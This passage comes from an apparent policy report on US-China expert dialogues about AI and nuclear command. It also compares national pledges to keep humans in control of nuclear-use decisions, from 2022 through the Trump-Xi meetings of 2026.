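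R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the same talks, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials listen because they have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies, and because they can use an idea or drop it with "total deniability". That deniability also makes influence very hard to trace, since an official who adopts an idea doesn't have to say where it came from.

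Little of what participants say becomes public. For the nuclear dialogues, the two sides agreed on a brief news release, and the American organisers published some of their summaries. Brookings and Tsinghua published nothing about their talks for the first few years. Chris Meserole, who helped start them, said on a public panel in January 2025 that the privacy had built trust. Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), which records the panel, is the fullest first-hand account of that dialogue.

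### The US-China nuclear dialogues, 2004 to 2019

In the mid-2000s the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, wanted the American and Chinese militaries to "demystify" themselves to each other. Beijing was reluctant to hold official nuclear talks, so the Pentagon paid for unofficial ones. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020) counts 22 meetings, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii, which cost the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency about $5 million. Officials met on nuclear matters only a handful of times over the same period. One promising seminar at the Pentagon in April 2008 had no follow-up, because an American arms sale to Taiwan led to a general suspension of military exchanges.

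The American organisers were at first the Center for Strategic and International Studies and later mainly Pacific Forum, a think tank in Honolulu. Their Chinese partners were two organisations with ties to the PLA and the foreign ministry. The first Beijing meeting had 29 participants, who presented written papers and took questions. Later Beijing meetings had more than 80, including generals, weapons scientists and arms control ambassadors. Officers from the force that operates China's land-based nuclear missiles stayed away at first, then sat silently along the back wall, and eventually gave papers of their own. The Hawaii meetings were more academic and sometimes included crisis simulations.

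Chinese participants arrived at the early meetings with prepared talking points, and Santoro and Gromoll estimate that it took three to five years before people spoke freely. In the late 2000s, the Chinese began to disagree with one another in front of the Americans. In 2008, according to Roberts, they argued openly over whether China should keep, drop or attach conditions to its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, a debate that was absent from China's official statements.

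The two sides explain the end of the talks differently. American officials were frustrated that Beijing still refused an official dialogue, and had come to think Beijing was using the unofficial one as a substitute. China had also failed to host a meeting in 2018 or 2019 and was sending less senior people. Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general who wrote a chapter of Roberts's volume, puts more weight on the collapse in relations after 2017. China postponed the 2018 meeting in response to American sanctions on the PLA's equipment department, while Chinese participants had trouble getting visas and some faced harassment at American airports. These explanations are compatible, since the difficulty of entering the United States probably made senior Chinese officers less likely to attend. The last meeting took place in Hawaii in June 2019, and according to Yao, DTRA formally ended the series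 in March 2020.

The talks ended before AI became a serious part of them. Yao lists it among the topics discussed, but Li Bin of Tsinghua University writes in the same volume that AI and several other new technologies had received "little or no attention". They may both be right, since AI could have been on the agenda without getting much time. The dialogues are therefore good evidence of how perceptions spread, but they tell us very little about what either side thought of AI in nuclear command and control.

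### How talks correct and distort perceptions

The dialogues most clearly corrected American views of China's no-first-use policy. Yao reports that after several rounds the Americans stopped questioning whether the policy was genuine, although they still doubted that it would hold in extreme circumstances. Roberts broadly agrees, writing that the Americans came to see the policy as the product of careful deliberation and that China had built a force consistent with it.

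Another misunderstanding concerned missile defence. American officials had long assured China that their shield did not threaten it, because it could not stop a large attack. Chinese experts replied that China planned only to retaliate with whatever survived a first strike. That might be very few missiles, and the shield might stop a dozen warheads even if it could not stop hundreds. The American participants understood this, but Roberts writes that the United States did not change its assurances as a result. By 2009 the participants had compiled a "substantial catalogue" of misperceptions on both sides and found that leaders had little interest in addressing them.

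Conveying a worry accurately can backfire. When the Americans raised concerns that China kept nuclear and conventional missiles in the same places, the Chinese answered that these concerns made them more confident in the practice. An opponent who cannot tell which missiles are nuclear may hesitate to attack any of them. A government that learned of a rival's fears about its nuclear AI could likewise decide that those fears were useful.

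The choice of participants can also mislead. Roberts says that China's experts appeared to be unanimous in advising their leaders to accept official nuclear talks, but the Communist Party rejected the advice. An American who assumed the experts spoke for Beijing would have wrongly expected it to accept. This problem is probably worse for AI, because the people who know what software runs in a nuclear command centre can rarely talk about it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that such talks could disclose AI capabilities that governments have security reasons to hide. A careful organiser will therefore avoid some of the facts that could best correct a misperception.

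Participants sometimes recite positions they have no freedom to change. Santoro and Gromoll recall that each side would state its position on Taiwan and move on. A newcomer could mistake a recited position for a strong personal conviction, and a veteran might dismiss a real worry because it sounded scripted.

Translation caused trouble for years. To Chinese participants, "deterrence" suggested blackmail, so they looked alarmed when an American spoke of wanting to strengthen it. The Americans used "strategic stability" to mean that neither side had reason to strike first or to race for more weapons, but Chinese experts took it to cover the whole balance of power, which made an American appeal for stability sound like a plan to hold China down. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, says the two sides eventually put the issues aside and worked on common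 vocabularies, though they never agreed on some terms.

Written records of a discussion can also introduce errors. The automated transcript of the Brookings panel, which carries a warning to check it against the recording, often renders "AI" as "air". An audience member's question about whether the United States and China are bound to race for AI superiority appears as a question about "air superiority".

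### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue on AI

The dialogue most relevant to AI in nuclear command began in October 2019, four months after the last Hawaii meeting. After Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a session on AI at a conference that July, Brookings proposed a regular exchange. The two institutions had held 11 rounds by January 2025 and 14 by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They met in third countries, and online during the pandemic.

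Meserole traced the idea to the alarm that followed AlphaGo's victories at Go and to talk of an AI arms race in both capitals. He worried that each side might wrongly believe that the other did not understand how AI can fail and would therefore deploy it carelessly, which would give each a reason to cut corners on safety to keep up. Early in the dialogue, the two teams exchanged memos on how they thought AI systems could go wrong. Meserole believes the memos helped to counter the argument for rushing, because each side could see that the other knew the dangers. This is a founder's assessment, and he gave no example of a decision that the memos changed.

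Jacquelyn Schneider, who also worked on the language-model war games described earlier, designed many of the dialogue's scenarios. The first were short hypothetical cases, some involving AI and nuclear use, and Schneider was surprised that the group was ready to discuss them. Later the Americans and Chinese played games in mixed teams. Schneider wrote the scenarios so that players could not tell which country had suffered the accident, which made it harder for them to defend their own country by default. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and the differences between their proposals showed what each feared most, though none of the panellists said what those differences were.

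Much of the other work was on terminology. The teams published parallel glossaries of AI terms in August 2024, and CISS now counts three reports on the subject. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who worked on them, said that when the group discussed "meaningful human control", it tried to find out why the two sides understood the term differently rather than aiming only for a common definition. This is slower than drafting a joint statement, but it should make a later statement harder to misread.

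An article by one of the members shows why such details matter. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a collection led by Sisson, Sun Chenghao of CISS writes that nuclear command must keep a human either "in the loop" or "on the loop". A system with a human on the loop acts without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can step in. That is a weaker safeguard, and the difference would be enormous for a launch decision. A summary saying that a Chinese expert wants human control over nuclear weapons would be accurate but would omit this distinction, which most needs clarifying. Sun may not have meant to allow the weaker arrangement for the launch itself, since the same sentence also covers the identification of conventional targets. Sun also warns that in many systems the human role has shrunk to formal approval, a complaint that many American critics share.

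Sun has since written, in the volume by Xiao and colleagues, that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic and that both countries should consider AI's possible benefits there. This is close to the position of American officials who want AI in supporting roles. On the American side, Kahl has proposed that the two countries promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command. Kahl also points out that it is extremely difficult to tell from the outside which drones or satellites contain AI. A participant's word may therefore be the best evidence the other side has, even if the participant knows little about classified systems.

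Schneider told the panel that the United States had published and discussed its policies on military AI, while the group was still waiting for comparable public documents from China. The Americans and Chinese disagreed about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. In January 2025, Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, doubted that existing methods would lead to it, although Xiao Qian of CISS said other Chinese experts strongly disagreed. Schneider argued that what leaders believe about AI matters more than whether those methods would succeed, because leaders who believe a system thinks as well as they do may be willing to let it make decisions.

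### Whether news of conventional AI raised nuclear fears

There seems to be no published first-hand account in which a participant in these talks says that reports about Maven or Lavender made experts worry about nuclear command. If the reports had had that effect, one would expect some participants to have said so.

Andrew Forrest, the founder of the Minderoo Foundation, opened the January 2025 panel by saying that the wars in Gaza and Ukraine had put the dangers of AI "on full display", with machines making decisions based on the information they had been fed. Moments later he praised the American and Chinese leaders for agreeing that humans would control nuclear weapons. Forrest clearly saw AI in those wars and human control of nuclear weapons as related subjects, but he was speaking as a donor and did not suggest that any state had automated its nuclear forces.

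The experts on the panel described a different way for conventional danger to become nuclear. In Schneider's games, an AI error in a conventional war leads to escalation neither side wanted. Lu recalled that almost everyone in these discussions kept stressing the need for a human in the loop. People can fear this kind of escalation without believing that AI has spread into nuclear command, because the conventional accident is dangerous enough by itself.

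Written commentary sometimes discusses conventional military AI alongside AI in nuclear command. Yuan (2026) cites a book on Project Maven and an article on the Iran war immediately before stating that nuclear-armed states are integrating AI into their command systems, but supports the nuclear claim with a separate report by the Federation of American Scientists. In May 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese analysts hoped for more detailed talks on human control of nuclear weapons. The same article described the heavy American use of AI against Iran, but the analysts did not say that this had made them worry about AI in nuclear command.

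The lack of testimony is only weak evidence that participants do not think this way. They may have often expressed this view in private meetings, and the attribution rules would have kept it from being published.

### Did the talks influence governments?

In 2021 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies published a joint report called *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*. It examined how a cyber intrusion into nuclear command networks could lead to miscalculation, since the victim might not know who was responsible or what the intruder wanted. Both institutions were well connected and willing to sign the report, but Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University who has taken part in several US-China track two dialogues, writes that its points "were not reflected in US-China policy outcomes".

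Jiang's verdict does not prove that the report had no effect, since officials may have read it and become more careful without saying so, but no agreement followed. Kahl's later proposal on interference with nuclear command and one of Jiang's own address much the same danger, which suggests that experts are still interested in the idea but that neither government has been persuaded to adopt it.

Members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue claim more success, pointing to the November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear use. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says that five years of the dialogue laid the groundwork for it. At the panel, Kahl said more cautiously that the principle had emerged as an area of agreement in the talks and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest went furthest and credited the glossary, which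 had come out only three months before the statement.

The claim is consistent with the dates, and the mechanism is plausible. The talks could have shown American officials that Chinese experts would accept the principle, and they gave both sides practice in discussing it. But everyone making the claim helped to run, fund or publicise the dialogue, and none of them cites a negotiator or a document to support it.

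Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, notes that the United States had already committed itself in 2022 to keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, so track two dialogues aren't needed to explain the American position. It is less clear why Beijing agreed to name nuclear weapons in 2024, since China's 2021 position paper had referred only to "relevant weapon systems" and nobody has published evidence from inside the Chinese government. Saalman adds that a Chinese white paper of November 2025 went back to the broader phrase. That may only be an official reusing older language, but it gives some reason to doubt that the dialogues had changed Beijing's thinking for good.

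Official talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, between the early rounds of the dialogue and the leaders' statement. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings and takes part in the dialogue, called the meeting "shambolic" and said the sides arrived expecting different agendas. Sun describes it as a cautious but meaningful step. Even on Sun's more favourable account, five years of unofficial discussion had not automatically given officials the mutual understanding that the experts had reached.

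The dialogue probably made the 2024 statement somewhat easier to reach but did not cause it. The outcome may have differed from the Carnegie-Shanghai case because the promise restricted governments less. Neither leader wanted to give up the launch decision, so promising to keep it hardly constrained them. A promise to stay out of each other's nuclear networks would restrict what spies and military planners could do. Jiang notes that the United States has pursued "left of launch" operations for years, and such a promise could rule out some of the cyberattacks they involve. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the older dialogues, where experts found it easier to clear up misunderstandings than to get governments to give anything up.

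Santoro, who helped to organise those older talks, calls the question of whether they had any real impact "most certainly unanswerable". Roberts considers them a success because both sides learned a great deal, but lists the failure to start official talks among the disappointments. Their assessments deserve some caution because DTRA sponsored the work of both, but are still more modest than the claims made for the AI dialogue.

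### Meetings in 2025 and 2026

Peach's account of a July 2025 meeting in Shanghai does not include AI among the participants' main nuclear worries. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences organised the meeting with a Harvard University project and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. Peach reports that the Chinese participants were most concerned about the Golden Dome missile shield, and the Americans about China's growing arsenal. The Chinese explained that people in China now consider the country's existing arsenal too small even for minimum deterrence. The closest the account comes to AI is a suggestion that the two countries discuss the responsible use of emerging technologies. The two presidents met that October but talked mostly about economics.

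AI then moved up the official agenda, though mainly for reasons other than nuclear command. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. At a United Nations conference in Geneva that summer, Edelman and Xiao described the Brookings-Tsinghua talks together. In a Brookings podcast recorded there, Hass said the most pressing issues for the official talks seemed to be AI-assisted cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure. Edelman had heard from Chinese and other contacts that they were also worried about AI-assisted bioterrorism, but doubted that the two presidents could discuss something so sensitive. Neither mentioned nuclear command as a likely subject. In September, the Center for American Progress wrote in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that it expected officials to meet later that month.

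Tsinghua CISS observes that both governments increasingly treat AI safety as a strategic issue, but that mistrust between them has also grown. Experts may therefore still have much to do even with more official contact. Sun recommends that the governments not rush into military talks, and that scholars and retired officers work out the details of nuclear risk in the meantime.

Much less information is public about dialogues between other countries. Jiang says that several China-Europe track two dialogues, as well as US-China ones, are discussing how AI could contribute to a nuclear crisis and how to build on the 2024 commitment. Jiang does not name the dialogues or report what anyone said in them. Bibliographies such as those of the European Leadership Network can show what experts in each country write, but not how they would respond to one another.

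American and Russian nuclear experts have a much longer history of contact than American and Chinese ones. Santoro observes that this contact neither prevented nor limited the collapse of relations between the American and Russian governments.

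## Official statements that humans will control nuclear weapons

A state's formal assurances about AI and nuclear weapons come from official documents and leaders' meetings, because experts at unofficial dialogues cannot commit their governments. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have given some such assurance. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet that the American group last reviewed in July 2026, quotes statements from the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. It has no entry for Israel or North Korea. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the weapons, but it also provides for an "automatic" strike.

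The association calls the result a "broad but loose consensus". It is loose because the governments have promised different things. Some have promised only that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Others' promises also cover steps before the decision, such as assessing a warning, and after it, such as sending the order. Knowing that a state supports human control is therefore not enough to tell how much AI it could use without breaking its promise.

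### The 2022 statements

The American pledge began as a recommendation from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In 2021 the commission proposed that the United States and other key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted the United States to discuss with Russia and China how AI affects crisis stability.

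Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, says he suggested in mid-2021 that the United States pledge not to use AI to make nuclear decisions. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former officials, he recalled that Pentagon officials found the idea strange and wondered why anyone would want to do that. He thinks the pledge got into the Nuclear Posture Review, an administration's main statement of nuclear policy, partly because officials had more important things to argue about.

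In its Nuclear Posture Review, published in October 2022, the Biden administration promised to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers telling the president what is happening, and "executing" covers carrying out an order. Because the pledge also applies to decisions to end nuclear use, software alone could not decide whether the United States should stop or continue firing. The word "critical" leaves out less important actions, which the pledge does not identify.

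The phrase "in the loop" comes from policy on conventional weapons. Under a Pentagon definition from 2012, a human is in the loop if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise each target. This definition works for a missile, but an early-warning computer does not select targets, so it is unclear what it would mean for a human to be in its loop. The Arms Control Association notes that there are no agreed definitions of how states may use AI tools in nuclear operations.

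In June 2022, the British government promised in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. The word "political" places control with elected leaders, so leaving control to a duty officer would not meet the promise. The wording openly allows for AI somewhere in the nuclear system and does not mention the work that informs a decision.

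That August the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the periodic review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The three governments promised "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing "sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. This promise has the same scope as the American sentence but uses more general terms in place of "in the loop" and "the President". France has relied on the joint paper since then and referred to it in its report to the 2026 review conference.

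Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the National Security Council and the other guest in the ChinaTalk interview, remembers the American sentence coming first, with Britain and France adopting versions later in the year. The British and French versions were published before the American one. Vaddi could still be right about the order of drafting, because the Pentagon had finished a classified version of its review that spring, months before the public one appeared.

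### The Seoul Blueprint and the Biden-Xi statement

In September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at a summit in Seoul on responsible AI in the military domain. The Blueprint calls it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement in the same actions that the three allies had listed in 2022. It is not legally binding. Most of its supporters have no nuclear weapons, so they were expressing a view about other countries' conduct. The nuclear-armed supporters on the Arms Control Association's list are the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan.

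China sent representatives to Seoul but did not endorse the Blueprint. The Blueprint covers military AI in general, and a government could reject it because of a passage on another subject. China's decision therefore does not show that it opposed human control of nuclear weapons.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also discussed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully. This wording omits the terms "informing" and "executing" from the longer American formula, along with its reference to ending nuclear use. The omissions suggest that Beijing would not accept the American formula, although American negotiators may have preferred a short sentence that was easier to agree on.

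According to Vaddi, the United States had worked for a couple of years to get such a statement from China. He calls the result "much simpler, less expansive" than the American pledge, but still counts it as a success because both governments put the same sentence in their readouts, the official summaries each side publishes after a meeting. McGuire adds that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy. But Vaddi would not call the sentence an agreement, and says it shows only that the two countries have the same intent. Experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had discussed the principle for years beforehand, but their influence on the outcome is uncertain.

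Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, clarified that the statement did not respond to an imminent plan by either side to give AI control over nuclear weapons, which such a promise can lead people to suspect. This fits McGuire's account of the 2022 pledge, in which the proposal puzzled Pentagon officials because they had no such plan. The statement is therefore poor evidence that American intelligence had discovered a Chinese project, or that Chinese intelligence had discovered an American one.

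Sullivan's reassurance is limited, however. He could speak with authority about American plans, but he relied on Chinese officials and American intelligence for what he knew of China's. His statement also covered only imminent plans to hand the decision to AI, not long-term research or the use of AI in warning or planning software.

### Russia, India, Pakistan and China's later wording

Russia made its clearest statement in a report to the 2026 NPT review conference. According to a machine translation quoted by the Arms Control Association, Russia promised that human involvement and judgement would always be "decisive" where nuclear weapons are concerned, with strict oversight by its top military and political leaders. *Messages from Moscow*, an article in the Strategic Simplicity newsletter, translates the same passage and the lines around it. In those lines, Russia notes that its published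 doctrine gives the president the decision on nuclear use, and calls its approach "an absolute constant". The article's author knew of no earlier Russian statement like it and found it encouraging.

A person can play the "decisive" role even if software does most of the preparation, which is close to what the Defence Ministry researchers quoted earlier in this report recommended in 2021. The statement would not necessarily rule out Perimeter, the Soviet-era retaliation system, if a crew in a bunker still takes the final step. But Perimeter exists for the case in which the leadership is dead, which is hard to reconcile with a doctrine under which the president decides.

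Russia has also resisted attempts to make such promises more precise. In its comments on a UN resolution about military AI, it called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and said that the human decision-maker is responsible for any use of force. But it wanted states to be free to exercise control by various means, and it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because, it said, international law does not clearly define them. The complaint about vagueness is fair, but keeping the terms out leaves each state to judge whether its own arrangements are good enough.

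In its comments on the same resolution, Pakistan used the term that Russia rejects. It noted that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, said that it supported the principle, and urged all "nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. Under the NPT, that term covers only five states, and Pakistan is not one of them, so on a strict reading Pakistan was asking others to adopt the principle without committing itself. It has come closer to a commitment of its own by endorsing the Seoul Blueprint, which also gives it, on paper, a broader position than China's.

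India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". This is a direct promise about India's own conduct. It may be wider than the Biden-Xi sentence, because "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" could include moving them or putting them on alert, as well as using them. But Misri's sentence does not mention the information people would use to make those decisions.

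In its November 2025 arms control white paper, China returned to the phrase "relevant weapons systems", which presumably includes nuclear weapons but does not name them. China also wrote that humans should "take the ultimate responsibility". This could mean that a person must make the final choice, or that a person must answer for the result regardless of who or what made the choice.

### Three test cases

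These wordings have different practical implications for particular uses of AI. The table gives the most natural reading of four of the wordings. None of the governments has published its own reading.

| Statement | AI filters warning data | AI recommends a strike option | AI launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review and US-British-French paper, 2022 | Allowed, with a person involved if the filtering is "critical" | Allowed, with a person involved in preparing the advice | Ruled out |
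| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Not covered | Not covered, provided a person decides | Ruled out, with some doubt about systems that a leader activates in advance |
| Indian statement, 2026 | Not covered | Not covered, provided a person decides | Ruled out, with the same doubt |
| Russian report, 2026 | Allowed if human judgement stays "decisive" | Allowed on the same condition | Ruled out if no person has a decisive role |

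Filtering is the hardest case for the American text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program receives 1,000 tracks from satellites and radars, discards 990 as debris or noise, and shows the remaining ten to officers. Humans are in the loop only for those ten, so if one of the discarded tracks is a real missile, the president will not hear about it. The Biden-Xi sentence does not address this problem, because a person still makes the decision, though with worse information.

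The American pledge covers informing the president, so it could be read as requiring a person to approve all 990 rejections, which would make the filter useless. It could also be read as requiring people only to assess the ten remaining tracks, on the view that filtering out debris is not a critical action. The US government almost certainly intends something like the looser reading, since its early-warning systems are already semi-automated, as Agahi notes. The pledge therefore permits the filter, and the protection it gives depends on what officials count as critical.

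McGuire says people sometimes misstate the pledge as "no AI in NC3", which he calls "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to greatly benefit early warning and detection. Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as writing in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission, where they help analyse and interpret large streams of data. This is consistent with the actual pledge as long as people still assess the software's output, but a foreign analyst who thinks the United States has promised to keep AI out of its nuclear systems would take it as proof of bad faith.

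The American and Biden-Xi texts differ most clearly in the second case, in which AI recommends a strike. If a program ranks three prepared strikes, a president who picks the top one has kept to the Biden-Xi sentence, even after a minute's thought and without knowing how the program ranked them. Under the American pledge, the ranking is part of informing the president, so a person has to be involved in producing it. An officer who checked it before the briefing would satisfy that requirement. If the ranking went straight to the president, the president would be the only human in the loop, and the government would have to argue that receiving the advice also counts as supervising it.

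Neither text prohibits this kind of advice. Vaddi says it might appeal to planners because, in a nuclear war, software could show a president that a target no longer matters or that another weapon has already destroyed it, when people could not keep track of so much in the time available. The texts also set no minimum for how much time the human must have or how much they must understand. The Israeli officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names were in the loop by the Pentagon's definition, since each strike needed their approval.

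All the texts rule out a machine that starts a nuclear war on its own initiative. They are less clear about a machine that acts on a decision someone made earlier. A leader might activate a system during a crisis that fires hours later, when its sensors detect nuclear explosions. The state could claim to have respected the Biden-Xi sentence, because the leader made the decision by switching the system on. The American pledge leaves much less room for this claim, since it also requires a person in the loop for the critical actions that carry out a decision.

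Vaddi describes a more modern version of the problem, in which a president approves "option 1A", the destruction of an opponent's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike the individual targets without further approval. A human has decided to use nuclear weapons, as the Biden-Xi sentence requires, but software has chosen where some of them land. Vaddi says that no American nuclear delivery system works this way, and wonders whether people might see benefits in it thirty years from now. McGuire would be comfortable with a bright line against fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future. The 2022 pledge arguably draws that line already, because choosing a nuclear weapon's target is hard to see as anything but critical.

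Even the American pledge may be weaker in practice than on paper. McGuire insists that a human must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects leaders to delegate once the weapons have been launched, perhaps even letting AI make some decisions about further use. The 2022 pledge applies "in all cases", with no exception for a nuclear war that has already begun. If McGuire is right, the United States would break its pledge during a nuclear war, when it would be hardest to keep.

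The word "control" also creates uncertainty, because it is looser than "in the loop". Someone who can veto a launch but does not have to approve it has some control over the decision, though the Pentagon would describe that person as "on the loop". Beijing and Washington could both sincerely affirm human control while one of them meant only the power to veto a launch.

### Legal status and the Trump administration's wording

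None of these statements is a treaty. The 2022 review bound the Biden administration politically, but later administrations could change the policy. The joint paper and the national reports to NPT conferences declare policy to the other NPT members but are not part of the treaty. UN General Assembly resolutions on the subject, including resolution 80/23, do not bind states either. The Biden-Xi sentence was a shared affirmation by the two leaders, and Biden left office two months later.

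The United States has one relevant law, Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, in which Congress set out a policy on "positive human actions". It is the most durable of the American texts because a president cannot repeal a statute alone. But it is a statement of policy rather than a prohibition, and it uses "should" instead of "shall". Its principle covers only carrying out the president's decisions, whereas the 2022 review also covered informing them. A program that misled the president would therefore not breach it, provided that people carried out the resulting order.

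When President Trump returned to office in 2025, it was unclear whether the 2022 human-in-the-loop pledge would last. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the Senate on 3 March 2026 that there would be no new Nuclear Posture Review. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026) reports that Colby considered the first Trump administration's 2018 review sufficient. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* reports that he also called that administration's declaratory policy, its public statements about when it would use nuclear weapons, "very good". Because the 2018 review predates the pledge, a foreign government that took Colby literally could have concluded that the pledge had lapsed.

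The administration clarified its position in May 2026 in its report to the NPT review conference. It promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both "informing and executing" presidential decisions on starting or ending nuclear use. The most important wording of the 2022 pledge therefore remains American policy, and the Arms Control Association treats the new sentence as a reaffirmation.

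However, the 2026 promise omits a phrase from the 2022 version, which covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing the decisions. The change could make the promise stricter, since actions that are not critical are no longer exempt. It could also make the promise looser. The old wording required a person to take part in every critical step, from assessing the warning to drafting the options, but an official might argue that the new wording requires only one person somewhere in the process. The drafters may only have wanted a shorter sentence, but an analyst in Beijing or Moscow who compares the two versions cannot be sure.

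The wording could change again. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reported in August that Colby was leading a less formal "nuclear strategy review" at the Pentagon. The review could repeat the pledge, alter it or leave it out, and an omission would be hard for outsiders to interpret.

### The Washington summit of September 2026

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and both governments then published lists of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list. The seventh item is a China-US AI Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, together with a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The list mentions nuclear weapons only in connection with Iran's promise not to develop them.

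The White House's entry on AI was nearly identical, except that it called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both versions. The American text refers to an "SI Dialogue" and "SI incidents" and does not mention nuclear weapons. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text nevertheless uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless in itself, but it shows that the two records differ even on a name the leaders had reportedly agreed to use.

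In those passages, neither government defined an "incident". The term could cover a cyberattack by an AI agent, a laboratory accident or a military system that behaved unexpectedly. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) quotes China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, as saying the aim is to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, which suggests concern about criminals and terrorists more than nuclear command. A ChinaTechNews headline compared the channel to a nuclear hotline, but the comparison is the outlet's own, and readers could easily take it to mean that the channel is for nuclear emergencies.

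The two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This agreement had no explicit connection with AI, but it may be the more relevant result for nuclear risk. Officers could use such an arrangement to ask about a puzzling alert, whether or not software had caused it. At the time of the summit, however, the memorandum was still only planned, and Xinhua listed it separately from the eight results.

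### The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about AI and military force. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the understanding in three ways during the interview: humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

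The three versions differ in scope. The promise about "any military decisions" would cover a drone's choice of a single target, whereas the other two apply only to major operations, and Bessent did not explain what counts as major. "Involved" is also a weak word, because it covers a person who watches a system and could switch it off, as well as an officer who approves a list without reading it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

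The Chinese account is different. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as something Xi urged, not as something the leaders agreed on, and the passage does not mention military decisions. The agreement it does report is to draw up a programme of action for a "constructive" relationship of strategic stability.

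| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: new talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| September: new channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| November: role of humans | Involved in military decisions, and always in major operations | AI in general stays under human control |
| November: status | An agreement between the presidents, according to Bessent | A proposal by Xi |
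| Nuclear weapons named in connection with AI | No | No |

In one sense, Bessent's version plainly covers a nuclear launch, since any use of nuclear weapons would be a major military action. An AI that launched them by itself would violate the understanding. Using AI to filter warning data would fall outside it, because filtering is not a military decision in the ordinary sense. AI that recommended a strike would be acceptable if a person then approved it. The results in all three cases are about the same as under the Biden-Xi sentence. The understanding also covers large conventional operations, but it requires only that a human be "involved", while the 2024 text requires human "control".

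The 2024 statement is still the stronger evidence of what Beijing accepts, because China itself published the sentence, which names nuclear weapons. The military part of the Shenzhen account comes only from a television interview with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had an interest in presenting the trip as a success. Bessent may still have been right, since readouts leave out much of what leaders discuss, and Xi, who had accepted human control of nuclear decisions in 2024, had little reason to object to a looser principle.

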